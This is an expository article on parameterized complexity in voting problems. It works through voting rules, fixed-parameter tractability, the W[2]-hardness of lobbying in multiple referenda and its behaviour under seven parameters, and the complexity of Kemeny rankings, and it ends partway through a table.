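# Parameterized complexity in social choice: finding the cases where hard voting problems become tractable

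## Elections, hard problems and complexity measured in several dimensions

Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a common decision, and elections are its main example. Researchers in computational social choice also study how long it takes to work out who won an election, and how long it would take somebody to work out how to rig the result. For many voting rules, at least one of these problems is NP-hard, so every known method needs an astronomical number of steps on some large elections. Parameterized complexity is a branch of theoretical computer science in which researchers measure the difficulty of such problems by the size of the input and also by some further quantity, such as the number of candidates or the number of votes a briber can afford to change. They then ask which of these quantities, when small, makes the problem tractable.

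### One election, several rules

An election consists of m candidates and n voters, and each voter ranks the candidates from best to worst. Some authors allow ties within a ranking, but strict rankings are the usual case. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Parameterized Algorithmics for Computational Social Choice*, define a voting rule as a function from elections to sets of winners (a set, because candidates can tie). Take thirteen voters and three candidates:

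| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | a > b > c |
| 4 | b > c > a |
| 2 | c > a > b |
| 2 | c > b > a |

Under the simplest rules, candidates get points for their positions in each voter's ranking. Plurality gives one point for each first place, so a wins with 5 points against 4 each for b and c. Under d-approval, each voter's top d candidates get one point each. With d = 2, b wins with 11 points against 7 for a and 8 for c. The Borda rule gives m − 1 points for a first place, m − 2 for a second and so on down to zero. Here b wins with 15 points against 12 each for a and c.

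Other rules start from head-to-head contests. Seven of the thirteen voters prefer a to b, nine prefer b to c, and eight prefer c to a. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. This election has none because the majorities form a cycle. Copeland's rule counts head-to-head wins, so a, b and c tie with one win each. Authors differ on how to score a drawn contest, but no contest can be drawn with thirteen voters. Maximin scores each candidate by the number of votes they receive in their worst head-to-head contest. The scores are 5 for a, 6 for b and 4 for c, so b wins.

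Dodgson's rule, which Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) proposed in 1876, elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps to become a Condorcet winner, where each swap exchanges two neighbours in one voter's ranking. Candidate b needs only one, because if an a > b > c voter moves b to the top, b's 7–6 defeat by a becomes a 7–6 win. Candidate a needs two swaps and c needs three, so b wins again. Kemeny's rule instead chooses a consensus ranking of all the candidates, the one with the fewest disagreements, where a disagreement is one voter ordering one pair of candidates the other way round. The ranking b > c > a has 4 + 7 + 5 = 16 disagreements, and the best of the other five rankings, a > b > c, has 18.

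Plurality, Borda, Copeland and maximin winners are easy to compute, even with millions of voters. Kemeny's rule is harder to compute. It looks for the ranking of all candidates that best agrees with the votes, and while three candidates allow six rankings, twenty allow about 2.4 × 10^18. Some methods avoid trying every ranking, but the problem remains hard. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that computing Kemeny scores and Dodgson scores is NP-hard, as Lindner and Rothe (2008) recount in *Fixed-Parameter Tractability and Parameterized Complexity, Applied to Problems From Computational Social Choice*.

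### What NP-hardness leaves out

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, illustrates a hard problem with the task of finding a clique of 300 Facebook users, meaning 300 users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed list is easy, since there are 44,850 pairs to look up. But nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than going through all the groups of 300.

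NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size. One problem reduces to another if a polynomial-time procedure translates each instance of the first into an instance of the second with the same answer. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore give polynomial-time algorithms for all of NP. Dorn (2023), in *Computational Complexity for Computational Social Choice*, illustrates the difference in speed with a machine that performs a billion operations a second. On an input of size n = 100, an algorithm that takes n^2 steps finishes in a hundredth of a millisecond, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 3 × 10^13 years.

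NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs of each size, and size is the only property of the input that is measured. In *A Basic Parameterized Complexity Primer*, Downey argues that in real life we always know something about a problem besides its size. Databases are a standard example. The database is huge and the query is short, so a method that is slow only in the length of the query may work well.

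Vertex Cover and Dominating Set are both NP-complete network problems, but the running times of their best known algorithms can differ enormously. Dorn describes Vertex Cover as placing at most k ice cream shops at the crossings of a town so that every street has a shop on at least one end. In Dominating Set, the shops must be placed so that every crossing either has a shop or is one street away from a crossing with a shop. Downey imagines a data set of 10^12 points from which a scientist expects to remove about 50 to clear up all conflicts. If the task has the form of Dominating Set, essentially the only known method is to try all selections, roughly (10^12)^50 = 10^600 of them. If it has the form of Vertex Cover, there is an algorithm with running time proportional to 1.2738^k plus k times the number of points. With k = 50, the exponential part comes to about 180,000 steps, which is negligible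 compared with the work of reading the data.

### Fixed-parameter tractability

Each instance of a parameterized problem has a size s and a second number κ, called the parameter. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or in the class FPT, if some algorithm solves every instance in at most f(κ) · s^c steps, where f is any computable function and c is a constant that does not depend on κ. It is in the larger class XP if the running time is at most s^f(κ), times a constant that may depend on κ. This is still polynomial for each fixed κ, but the exponent may grow with κ.

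The distinction matters in practice. Suppose an election has n = 1,000 voters and somebody wants to know whether changing k = 10 votes would alter the result. An algorithm that takes 2^k · n steps needs 1,024 × 1,000, or about a million, which a computer can finish almost instantly. An algorithm that takes n^k steps needs 10^30, which is far too many to be practical.

Membership in FPT does not guarantee a fast algorithm. In Dorn's quiz for students, 2^k · n^20 counts as an FPT running time, and so does a tower of several powers of two with k at the top, but n^k does not. Downey concedes that the factor f(k) could in principle be enormous, but replies that polynomial time has the same defect, since n^30,000,000 is a polynomial. That reply is fair, but Downey also lists published polynomial-time approximation algorithms with impractical running times such as n^15,000. An FPT result can lead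 to a practical algorithm, but one has to look at f to see whether anyone has found one.

One way to find an FPT algorithm is to shrink the input to a kernel, an equivalent instance that can be computed in polynomial time and whose size depends only on the parameter. In the ice cream problem, the algorithm discards crossings without streets. A crossing with more than k streets must get a shop, because otherwise all its neighbours would need one, and there are more than k of them. The algorithm therefore puts a shop there, removes its streets and lowers k by one. Once no such crossing is left, each remaining shop can serve at most k streets, so k shops can serve at most k². If more streets remain, the answer is no. Otherwise, for k = 10, at most 100 streets and 110 crossings are left, however large the town was, and trying all possibilities on them gives an FPT algorithm.

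Bredereck and colleagues note that a problem has a kernel exactly when it is in FPT. The less obvious direction is that every problem in FPT has a kernel. To prove this, suppose an algorithm solves any instance of size s within f(κ) · s^c steps, and we stop it after s^(c+1). If it has finished, a tiny instance with the same answer serves as the kernel. If it has not, then s is smaller than f(κ), so the original instance is already a kernel. Such a kernel may be enormous, so researchers prefer to find one whose size is polynomial in κ.

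Many results on elections with few candidates use a different tool, integer linear programming, which optimizes a linear function over whole numbers subject to linear constraints. Hendrik Lenstra proved in 1983 that integer linear programming is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to the number of variables.

### A "higher-dimensional" theory

Lindner and Rothe suggest that one might see parameterized complexity as "some kind of 'higher-dimensional' complexity theory". Classical theory measures complexity in one dimension, the input size, and gives each problem a single classification. Each parameter adds another dimension. A single voting problem becomes several parameterized problems, one for each quantity chosen as the parameter, and it can be in FPT for one parameter but intractable for another.

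Lindner and Rothe note that the approach helps only if there is reason to expect a small parameter value, because the parameter is a property of the instance and the user cannot choose it. In a presidential election, the number of candidates m is small and the number of voters n is huge. But when a meta-search engine merges the results of several search engines, the engines are the voters and the web pages are the candidates, so n is small. Dorn lists a budget, the variety among the votes, and the distance from a well-behaved electorate as other possible parameters in voting.

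### Evidence that no such algorithm exists

Researchers use parameterized reductions to argue that a problem lies outside FPT. Like an ordinary reduction, a parameterized reduction translates one problem into another while preserving the answer. It may take FPT time, but the new parameter must be bounded by a function of the old parameter alone. Many familiar reductions don't meet this condition. For example, an independent set in a network is a set of points with no links between them, and the remaining points always form a vertex cover. Looking for an independent set of size 10 among 1,000 points is therefore the same as looking for a vertex cover of size 990. This is a valid ordinary reduction but not a parameterized one, because 990 depends on the size of the network. Swapping links and non-links, however, is a valid parameterized reduction, because it turns cliques into independent sets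 of the same size.

Rod Downey and Michael Fellows used reductions of this kind to sort the seemingly intractable problems into levels, the W-hierarchy:

FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ … ⊆ XP.

The standard definition of W[1] and W[2] uses logical formulas. A formula here is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several statements to hold, where each statement is that some variable is true or that it is false. The problem is to decide whether all the clauses can be satisfied by making exactly k variables true. If clauses have at most three statements, this problem is complete for W[1], meaning that it belongs to W[1] and every other problem in W[1] reduces to it. If clauses can have any length, it is complete for W[2]. Independent Set is W[1]-complete and can be written with short clauses, each requiring that at least one of a link's two ends is not chosen. Dominating Set is W[2]-complete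 and needs long clauses, because for each point, either the point itself or one of its possibly very many neighbours must be chosen.

A W[1]-hard problem may still be in XP, and an n^k algorithm is practical with 1,000 voters and k = 2. Para-NP-hardness is worse, because it means that the problem is NP-hard even at some constant value of the parameter. For example, colouring a network so that linked points get different colours is NP-hard with three colours, so bounding the number of colours does not help. Similarly, a voting problem that stayed NP-hard with four voters would be para-NP-hard for the number of voters, n, and could not be in XP unless P = NP.

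### The assumptions underneath

These hardness results all depend on unproven assumptions. NP-hardness and para-NP-hardness are evidence of difficulty if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions have no polynomial-time algorithm. This question is still open in December 2026. W[1]-hardness depends on the stronger assumption that FPT ≠ W[1], and W[2]-hardness on FPT ≠ W[2]. Lower bounds on kernel size depend on a further assumption, that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes above NP, does not collapse. Under that assumption, Hans Bodlaender, Downey, Fellows and Danny Hermelin showed that some problems in FPT have no kernel of polynomial size. Academia Europaea's *Michael Fellows* page describes their 2009 paper as the foundation of such lower bounds.

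Downey's argument for believing that FPT ≠ W[1] starts from an abstract computer that may choose between several moves at each step. The problem is to decide whether such a machine can reach an accepting state within k steps. A machine of size s may have about s choices at each step, and so about s^k possible runs, and it is so opaque that there seems to be no way to avoid trying them. Independent Set is equivalent to this problem. Downey would find it hard to believe both that P ≠ NP and that someone could solve the machine problem in, say, s^3 steps for every k.

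Until October 2026 most specialists would have added the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of clauses with three entries each, needs at least 2^(cv) steps on v variables. ETH gave sharper lower bounds than the W-classes do. For example, it implied that no algorithm finds a clique of size k in f(k) · s^o(k) steps, so the exponent has to grow in proportion to k. But ETH is false. OpenAI released a proof, with a version for the proof checker Lean, and Anthropic followed with its own. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm reduces the exponent to the order of v · log log v / √(log v), which is eventually smaller than any fixed fraction of v. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof (Cook, *An elementary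 refutation of ETH*, 2026).

ETH has been refuted, so the bounds in older papers on voting that hold "unless ETH fails" now rest on a false assumption. The W-hardness results rest instead on the weaker assumption that FPT ≠ W[1]. ETH implied this assumption, so the refutation removes one argument for it, but does not imply that FPT = W[1]. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Siam, 2026), a paper on logical formulas from two weeks after the refutation, still relies on W[1]-hardness in the usual way, and argues that its running time is optimal by comparing it with the new 3-SAT algorithms.

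The episode also bears on what counts as a good reason for such beliefs. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch separates two grounds for thinking that P ≠ NP. The first is that many people have tried and failed to find fast algorithms, which is not mathematical evidence. The second, which Gasarch finds more compelling, is that a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Many failed attempts supported ETH. FPT ≠ W[1] also has some support of the second kind, on a smaller scale, because a fixed-parameter algorithm for Independent Set would yield one for the machine problem and every other problem in W[1].

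### How the field came about

Some ideas in parameterized complexity are older than its formal definitions. Database researchers knew in the 1980s that fixing the query makes query evaluation tractable, but in Downey's view, given in *The Birth and Early Years of Parameterized Complexity*, they missed the big difference between a parameter in the exponent of the input size and one that only multiplies the running time. In 1989 Karl Abrahamson, John Ellis, Fellows and Manuel Mata published a first, very cumbersome version of the theory. That same year, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, working without such a theory, gave efficient algorithms for hard voting problems when the number of candidates or voters is bounded.

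Downey met Fellows in December 1990 at a combinatorics conference in Palmerston North, New Zealand. Fellows left behind a copy of the 1989 paper. Downey studied it for a few days and proposed a much simpler definition, in which an instance is just an input paired with a parameter. By 18 December Fellows had described the idea behind the W-hierarchy in an e-mail. The W stands for weft, a measure of the logical depth of a circuit. They had a draft by March 1991 and submitted it to a leading theory conference, which rejected it. Their textbook came out in 1999.

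Fellows also helped bring the theory to voting. He co-authored a 2007 study of lobbying in referendums that Chen, Hatschka and Simola (2024), in *Computational Social Choice*, call the first of its kind. Lindner and Rothe wrote the first survey a year later, when the known results still fit in a few pages. In 2012, Betzler, Bredereck and colleagues published a fuller survey, *Studies in computational aspects of voting*, in a volume for Fellows's sixtieth birthday. They reviewed the NP-hard voting problems and the standard techniques. In 2014, Bredereck and colleagues set out nine research challenges, many of which other researchers have since met. Dorn and Schlotter (2017) wrote *Having a Hard Time?* to invite people in social choice into the subject. By 2024 the field had expanded beyond single-winner elections. Chen and colleagues focus their survey on choosing committees and forming coalitions,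 and some of the coalition problems are harder than NP.

### Two opposite wishes

According to Dorn (2011), in *Multivariate Algorithmics for Voting*, efficient algorithms are desirable for finding winners and consensus rankings, but dishonest interference with an election should be computationally hard.

The thirteen voters above illustrate the main forms of interference. In manipulation, voters cast insincere votes. Under plurality a wins, and the two voters with c > b > a get their least favourite candidate. If both put b first instead, b wins with 6 points against 5. In bribery, an outsider pays voters to change their votes. Here, paying one a > b > c voter to put b first is enough to make b win. In control, somebody changes the set of candidates or voters. Under the Borda rule b wins, but if the organizer removes c from the ballot, a beats b by 7 to 6. These moves are easy to see with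 three candidates, but finding them with many candidates and thousands of voters is a computational problem that is NP-hard for most voting rules.

The wish for hardness comes from a theorem of Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. With three or more candidates, every voting rule that lets each candidate win in some election and is not a dictatorship can sometimes be manipulated. Perhaps a good rule can at least make manipulation hard to plan, a defense that Dorn calls a "complexity shield" in lectures. Whether this shield works in practice is debated. Parameters matter to it because an NP-hard bribery problem may be easy when there are few candidates, as in most political elections.

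An FPT algorithm for the parameter m is welcome for finding a Kemeny ranking, but not for planning a bribery. Bribery algorithms can also have a legitimate use, however, because the same mathematics describes a party that spends its campaign budget on honest persuasion.

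## Lobbying in referendums and how parameters are chosen

*On complexity of lobbying in multiple referenda* (Christian, Fellows and colleagues, 2007) brought parameterized complexity into social choice, using votes simpler than rankings. Voters decide several yes-or-no questions at once, and an outside group, the lobby, wants a particular outcome on every question. The lobby knows how everybody intends to vote but can win over only k voters, who then vote on every question as the lobby wishes.

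### A table of ones and zeros

The votes form a table with a row for each of the n voters and a column for each of the m issues (here m counts issues instead of candidates). An entry is 1 if the voter agrees with the lobby on that issue, whether the lobby wants the proposal to pass or fail, and 0 otherwise. The lobbying problem is to decide whether changing at most k rows to all 1s can give every column more 1s than 0s.

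*A Multivariate Complexity Analysis of Lobbying in Multiple Referenda* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from the German parliament in 2013, with five faction leaders as the voters. A lobby wants parliament to recognize access to water as a human right and to ban the Nationalist Party, and it opposes financial help for Ireland and for Cyprus. Two of the leaders, Brüderle and Kauder, disagree with the lobby on all four issues. Each aid package has four supporters and one opponent, so the lobby must convert at least two leaders to defeat it. Converting Brüderle and Kauder is enough to get the result the lobby wants on all four issues.

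An example from a talk by Niedermeier (2013), in *On Multivariate Algorithmics and Structure Detection*, takes a little more thought:

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Converting this voter gains a vote on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | issues 1 and 2 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | issue 2 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | issues 1 and 3 |
| Voter 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | issues 2 and 3 |
| Voter 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | issues 1 and 3 |

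A majority of five voters is three, and every issue has two 1s, so each issue is one vote short. Converting one voter is not enough, because no voter has 0s in all three columns. Converting voters 1 and 3 is enough, because voter 1 supplies the missing votes on issues 1 and 2, and voter 3 supplies the one on issue 3. Seven of the ten possible pairs work. Voters 3 and 5 do not, because both already support issue 2, which would still be one vote short.

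So the lobby has to find voters whose 0s complement one another. This is easy with five voters, but with 1,000 voters and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 groups to try.

### The hardness proof

Christian and colleagues chose k, the number of voters the lobby can influence, as the parameter because a lobby with a fixed budget can realistically influence only a few people. They proved that the problem is W[2]-complete for k. They showed hardness by a parameterized reduction from Dominating Set, which asks whether a graph has k vertices such that every other vertex is adjacent to at least one of them.

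For a town with p crossings, the reduction builds a referendum with p + 1 issues and 2p − 2k + 1 voters. Each crossing has one issue and one voter. Christian and colleagues call the extra issue the template, and the remaining p − 2k + 1 voters are fillers.

1. On the issue for crossing v, the voter for crossing u votes 0 if a shop at u would serve v, meaning that u is v itself or one street away. Otherwise this voter votes 1.
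2. The fillers' votes on the issue for v are chosen so that the 0s win by exactly one vote. It does not matter which fillers cast which votes.
3. On the template issue, every crossing voter votes 0 and every filler votes 1.

For a town that consists of one straight road with crossings A, B, C, D and E, and for k = 2 shops, this gives seven voters and six issues:

| | Template | A | B | C | D | E |
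|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Voter D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Filler 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filler 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Shops at B and D serve the whole road, and converting voters B and D wins all six issues. The template issue is there to make fillers useless to the lobby. Converting filler 1 alone would win all five crossing issues, but the template issue would still need two more votes, and the lobby would have only one conversion left.

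In general, suppose first that k shops can serve the whole town, and the lobby converts the voters for the k crossings where those shops stand. On the template issue, the 0s were ahead by p − (p − 2k + 1) = 2k − 1 votes. Each conversion reduces this lead by two, so after k conversions the 1s win by one vote. On the issue for each crossing v, the 0s were ahead by one vote. Some shop serves v, so at least one of the converted voters had voted 0 there, and the 1s now win.

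Suppose the lobby can win every issue with k conversions. The template issue needs k more votes, and converting a filler adds none, so all k converted voters are crossing voters. The 0s were ahead on the issue for v, so at least one converted voter voted 0 on it. By rule 1, a shop at that voter's crossing would serve v. This holds for every v, so shops at the k converted voters' crossings serve the whole town.

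Rule 2 works only if there are enough fillers. If d crossing voters vote 0 on the issue for v, then p − k + 1 − d fillers must also vote 0 on it. This number must lie between 0 and p − 2k + 1, so d must lie between k and p − k + 1. Christian and colleagues ensure the lower bound by assuming that every crossing has at least k neighbours. Bredereck and colleagues, who start from a covering problem instead of a town, state both bounds. Both bounds hold for any town if we enter each crossing voter k times, add k − 1 voters who vote 0 on the template issue and 1 on everything else, and adjust the number of fillers to match. The copies give the lobby no new options, and the additional voters serve no crossing.

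The reduction takes polynomial time and leaves k unchanged, so lobbying is W[2]-hard for k.

Completeness also requires a proof that lobbying belongs to W[2]. This is difficult because a majority depends on counting votes, whereas the conditions typical of W[2] require that at least one of many things hold. Christian and colleagues translated the first kind of condition into the second. Suppose that k = 5 and an issue is three votes short of a majority, so that at least three of the five converted voters must have been opponents. This is the case exactly when every group of three among the five includes at least one opponent. The counting condition for each issue thus becomes a list of at most 2^k "at least one" conditions.

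W[2]-hardness, like NP-hardness, concerns only the worst inputs, which here may be artificial tables with a template issue and fillers. The theorem is therefore too weak to support the conclusion of Christian and colleagues that lobbying under direct democracy is "virtually impossible", even with complete information about the voters. They compared this protection with public-key cryptography, but a cipher would be worthless if only its most contrived keys were secure. They also remarked that the number of alternatives in a vote seldom exceeds 20, which counts against their conclusion.

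### The same problem under seven parameters

Bredereck and colleagues took up that remark in a 2012 conference paper and a longer 2014 journal article, studying how the difficulty of lobbying depends on quantities other than k. They assume that the lobby ignores issues it is already winning, so every column in the table has at least as many 0s as 1s.

| Parameter | Complexity of lobbying |
|---|---|
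| m, number of issues | FPT |
| n, number of voters | FPT |
| t, largest number of 0s in a row | FPT |
| k, number of voters to convert | W[2]-complete |
| g, largest number of votes missing on any issue | W[2]-hard |
| s, largest number of 1s in a row | polynomial for s ≤ 2, NP-hard from s = 3 |
| k′, how far k falls short of a bare majority of the voters | NP-hard already for k′ = 1 |

Few voters make the problem easy for a dull reason, since an algorithm can try all 2^n groups of voters. Few issues help for a more interesting one. With m issues there are at most 2^m different rows, and voters with identical rows are interchangeable. The lobby only has to decide how many voters of each type to convert. In Niedermeier's table, voters 3 and 5 have the same row, 010, so there are four types. Write x with a row as its label for the number of converted voters of that type. The lobby then needs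 whole numbers that satisfy

- x₀₀₁ + x₀₁₀ ≥ 1 (issue 1),
- x₀₀₁ + x₁₀₁ + x₁₀₀ ≥ 1 (issue 2),
- x₀₁₀ + x₁₀₀ ≥ 1 (issue 3),

with a total of at most k, and with no type used more often than it occurs. If five million people voted in the same proportions, the numbers on the right would be larger, but there would still be four unknowns. This is an integer linear program with at most 2^m variables, so Lenstra's theorem puts the problem in FPT for m.

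For m = 20 the bound allows over a million variables, and the guaranteed running time is too long to be useful. Bredereck and colleagues themselves call the bound impractical. They also give a method that avoids integer programming. It goes through the voters one at a time, considers both converting each voter and leaving them alone, and records which combinations of missing votes the lobby can have gained so far and how many conversions each combination takes. There are at most (g + 1)^m such combinations. If no issue lacks more than ten votes (g = 10), the limit is 14,641 for four issues but about 7 × 10^20 for twenty. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, there is also no way to shrink every table to a kernel of size polynomial in m and k together.

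A greedy algorithm is much faster. It repeatedly converts a voter who has the most 0s on the issues that lack the most votes, and breaks ties by looking at the issues with the next largest shortfall. Bredereck and colleagues proved that this is optimal for up to four issues. For more issues, it converts at most g · ⌈log₂ m⌉ voters. Since the lobby must convert at least g voters, for 20 issues the algorithm converts at most five times the minimum number. With five issues, it may convert more voters than necessary. In their counterexample with six voters, two conversions are enough, but three voters tie for the first choice and a bad choice among them leads to three conversions.

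The logarithm comes from a counting argument. At least half of all entries are 0s, so some voter has 0s on at least half of the issues. If every issue lacks one vote (g = 1), converting this voter settles at least half of them, and the same argument applies to the rest. Twenty issues therefore never require more than five conversions. Trying all groups of about log₂ m voters solves this case in n^(log m) steps, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. Bredereck and colleagues showed that the case is complete for LOGSNP, a class that most researchers believe lies strictly between polynomial time and the NP-complete problems.

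The results for s and k′ are less encouraging. The lobby wins every issue if it converts any ⌈(n + 1)/2⌉ voters, but with a budget one smaller the question is NP-hard, even if no voter agrees with the lobby on more than three issues. The problem becomes easy if each voter agrees on at most two. After k conversions, every issue still needs b = ⌈(n + 1)/2⌉ − k votes from the unconverted voters, and the lobby wants to get these votes from as few of them as possible. A voter who agrees on two issues links those issues. The lobby should use as many links as it can without giving any issue more than b of them, which is a matching problem with a known polynomial algorithm.

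Bredereck and colleagues also ran the algorithms on real votes. They used 67 issues from recorded votes in the German parliament in 2012 and 2013, with 620 members as voters, and randomly chose up to 60 issues as the lobby's targets. The integer program solved every instance in less than 0.07 seconds, and the greedy algorithm found an optimal solution every time. On about 330,000 randomly generated tables, the integer program was slower but solved more than 95% within five minutes.

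The parliamentary votes were easy to solve despite having far more than 20 issues, probably because of party discipline. The 620 members had at most 103 different rows among them, though part of this similarity is artificial, because Bredereck and colleagues filled in absences and abstentions with the majority view of the member's party. In almost every instance, the number of conversions needed was also exactly g, the smallest possible. This cannot fully explain why the votes were easy, because the tables in their NP-hardness proof also have k = g. A parameter measuring k − g would therefore be zero on NP-hard instances.

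### Where parameters come from

Lobbying is a convenient model for the rest of the subject because its seven parameters cover most of the kinds that researchers use.

The obvious parameters to try first are the numbers of candidates, issues and voters, which measure the size of the election. Which of them is small depends on the application.

The solution size k is the number of votes to buy, candidates to delete or swaps to make. It is an appealing parameter because a small intervention should be quick to find, which Niedermeier describes as paying only for what one gets. But the solution is often large. One remedy is to measure its size relative to a bound known in advance. In Vertex Cover, for example, allowing fractions of a vertex makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the solution size, and the original problem is in FPT for the excess of k over this bound. The parameter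 k′ in lobbying uses an upper bound instead, measuring how far the budget falls below an amount that is certain to suffice.

Other parameters describe the structure of the votes, such as s, t, g and the number of different rows. For rankings, one can use the average disagreement between pairs of voters, or the number of peaks in a voter's preferences along a line of candidates.

Other parameters measure how far an election is from a class on which the problem is easy, for example by counting the changes needed to bring it into that class. The standard example in voting is the number of voters or candidates that must be deleted to make the electorate single-peaked. Komusiewicz and Niedermeier discuss many such distances for networks in *New Races in Parameterized Algorithmics*. In their list of research challenges, Bredereck and colleagues liken the distances for elections to treewidth, a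 widely used measure of how far a network is from being a tree.

Finally, one can combine parameters and look for an algorithm that is fast when all of them are small. Komusiewicz and Niedermeier point out that a second parameter can speed up an algorithm that is too slow in practice or make a W[1]-hard problem tractable.

### Choosing among them

A useful parameter should be small in the elections or networks that people care about. Komusiewicz and Niedermeier illustrate this with a network of about 750,000 computer scientists, linked if they have written a paper together. One task is to find a large group in which any two members have either written a paper together or share a co-author within the group. This problem is in FPT for the largest number of co-authors that anybody has, but that number is 804, because a few people collaborate very widely. The network's h-index, the largest h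 such that h people have at least h co-authors each, is only 208, but the problem is W[1]-hard for this parameter. An FPT algorithm for a smaller parameter is more useful but harder to find. Niedermeier recommends measuring many candidate parameters in real data before choosing one, and his group built a program that does this for networks.

A parameter is also more useful if it is quick to compute. One pass through the table gives g, so a lobby can quickly check whether its case is promising. The distance from an easy case may itself be hard to compute, and an algorithm that needs it must either compute it first or receive it with the input.

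The third consideration is whether the parameter helps explain where the hardness comes from. Lobbying is in FPT for n only because an algorithm can try every possibility. It is in FPT for m because voters with the same opinions are interchangeable, which also explains the parliamentary data, where m was large but the number of different rows was not.

Hardness proofs are a good place to look for parameters of this kind. Niedermeier advises going back to such a proof to "deconstruct intractability" by asking which quantities become large in the instances it constructs. The proof from Dominating Set produces tables with many issues, many voters and many 1s in a typical row. The shortfalls stay small, because the template issue lacks k votes and every other issue lacks one. So the proof shows that lobbying is W[2]-hard for g, but it leaves open whether few issues, few voters or few 1s per row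 would help, and in fact either few issues or few voters is enough to make the problem tractable.

A different proof shows that having few 1s per row does not help. It starts from the problem of covering a set with given subsets of at most three elements, and it produces tables with at most three 1s in any row but large shortfalls. In each proof, only one of g and s is small, so the problem might be tractable when both are. Bredereck and colleagues proved that it is, by counting the 1s in the table. Every issue has at least n/2 − g of them and every voter has at most s, so (n/2 − g) · m ≤ n · s. If g is at most n/4, then m ≤ 4s, so there are few issues and the voter-by-voter method is fast enough. If g is larger than n/4, then n < 4g, so there are few voters and the algorithm can try all groups of them.

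### How results carry over

A result for one parameter can carry over to another. If a parameter a is bounded by a function of another parameter b, then a is small whenever b is small, so an FPT algorithm for a is also an FPT algorithm for b. Hardness carries over in the opposite direction, from b to a. In lobbying, some voter has 0s on at least half of the issues, so m ≤ 2t, and tractability for m implies tractability for t. Also, g ≤ k unless the answer is trivially no, so W[2]-hardness for k implies W[2]-hardness for g.

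Combined parameters follow the same rule, because a sum is at least as large as each of its parts. *Separating Sets of Strings by Finding Matching Patterns is Almost Always Hard* (2016) states, for a problem about text patterns, that adding parameters to a list preserves tractability and removing them preserves intractability. Lobbying is therefore in FPT for m combined with any other parameter, and it stays NP-hard when either s or k′ is dropped from the pair.

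Komusiewicz and Niedermeier call a parameter a stronger than b if a is always at most a constant times b, while no such bound holds the other way round. Any function would be enough for membership in FPT, but they require a constant factor so that good running times and small kernels also carry over. For example, a running time of 2^a then becomes 2^(c·b) rather than 2^(b²). Guided by this definition, researchers who find an FPT algorithm look for a stronger parameter that still allows one. After a hardness proof, they try a weaker parameter, for instance by adding a second quantity to the first.

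For lobbying, relations of this kind settle most of the 127 possible combinations of the seven parameters, but not the pair g and k′. The greedy algorithm shows that the lobby never needs more than about g · log₂ m conversions. Since k + k′ is at least n/2, any nontrivial table has n ≤ 2(g · log₂ m + k′), and trying all groups of voters takes at most m^(2g+1) · 2^(2k′) steps, up to a constant factor. This puts the problem in XP, and in FPT for k′ whenever g is a fixed constant. Bredereck and colleagues left open whether an algorithm can remove g from the exponent of m.

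## Kemeny rankings: one problem under many parameters

Lobbying is easy when there are few voters, but Kemeny's rule is NP-hard with only three voters, so researchers have had to look for other parameters. John Kemeny proposed the rule in 1959, and people have since applied it to search results, genetic maps and sports. Part of its appeal is theoretical. Lindner and Rothe note that it is the only rule that is neutral (it treats all candidates alike), consistent (two groups of voters who separately arrive at the same ranking also arrive at it together) and Condorcet (a Condorcet winner always comes first).

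### Disagreements and majorities

The Kendall-tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of candidates that they order differently. It is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. The Kemeny score of a ranking is the sum of its distances from all the votes, and a Kemeny ranking is one with the lowest score, k. Bredereck and colleagues give an example with three voters and four candidates:

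| Voter | Ranking | Distance from a > b > c > d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a > b > c > d | 0 |
| 2 | a > b > d > c | 1 |
| 3 | c > b > a > d | 3 |

The ranking a > b > c > d has a score of 4. Every other ranking scores higher, because this one matches the majority preference on all six pairs. Four of the pairs have one dissenting voter each, and any ranking must disagree with at least one voter on each of those four.

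The score of a ranking has two parts. The first is the total size of the minorities over all pairs of candidates, which is the same for every ranking. The second is the sum of the margins of the majorities that the ranking overturns. If the majorities form no cycle, a ranking can agree with all of them, and the second part is zero. In the thirteen-voter election of the first section, the minorities add up to 6 + 4 + 5 = 15, but the majorities form a cycle, so every ranking must overturn at least one of them. Overturning b's defeat by a adds 1 to the score, overturning a's defeat by c adds 3, and overturning c's defeat by b adds 5. The smallest of these gives b > c > a, with a score of 16. With many candidates there are many overlapping cycles, and it is hard to find the overturned majorities with the smallest total margin that break them all.

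The complexity of this task depends heavily on the parameter:

| Parameter | Complexity of computing a Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|
| m, number of candidates | FPT, about 2^m · m² · n steps |
| n, number of voters | polynomial for n ≤ 2, NP-hard for every fixed n ≥ 3 |
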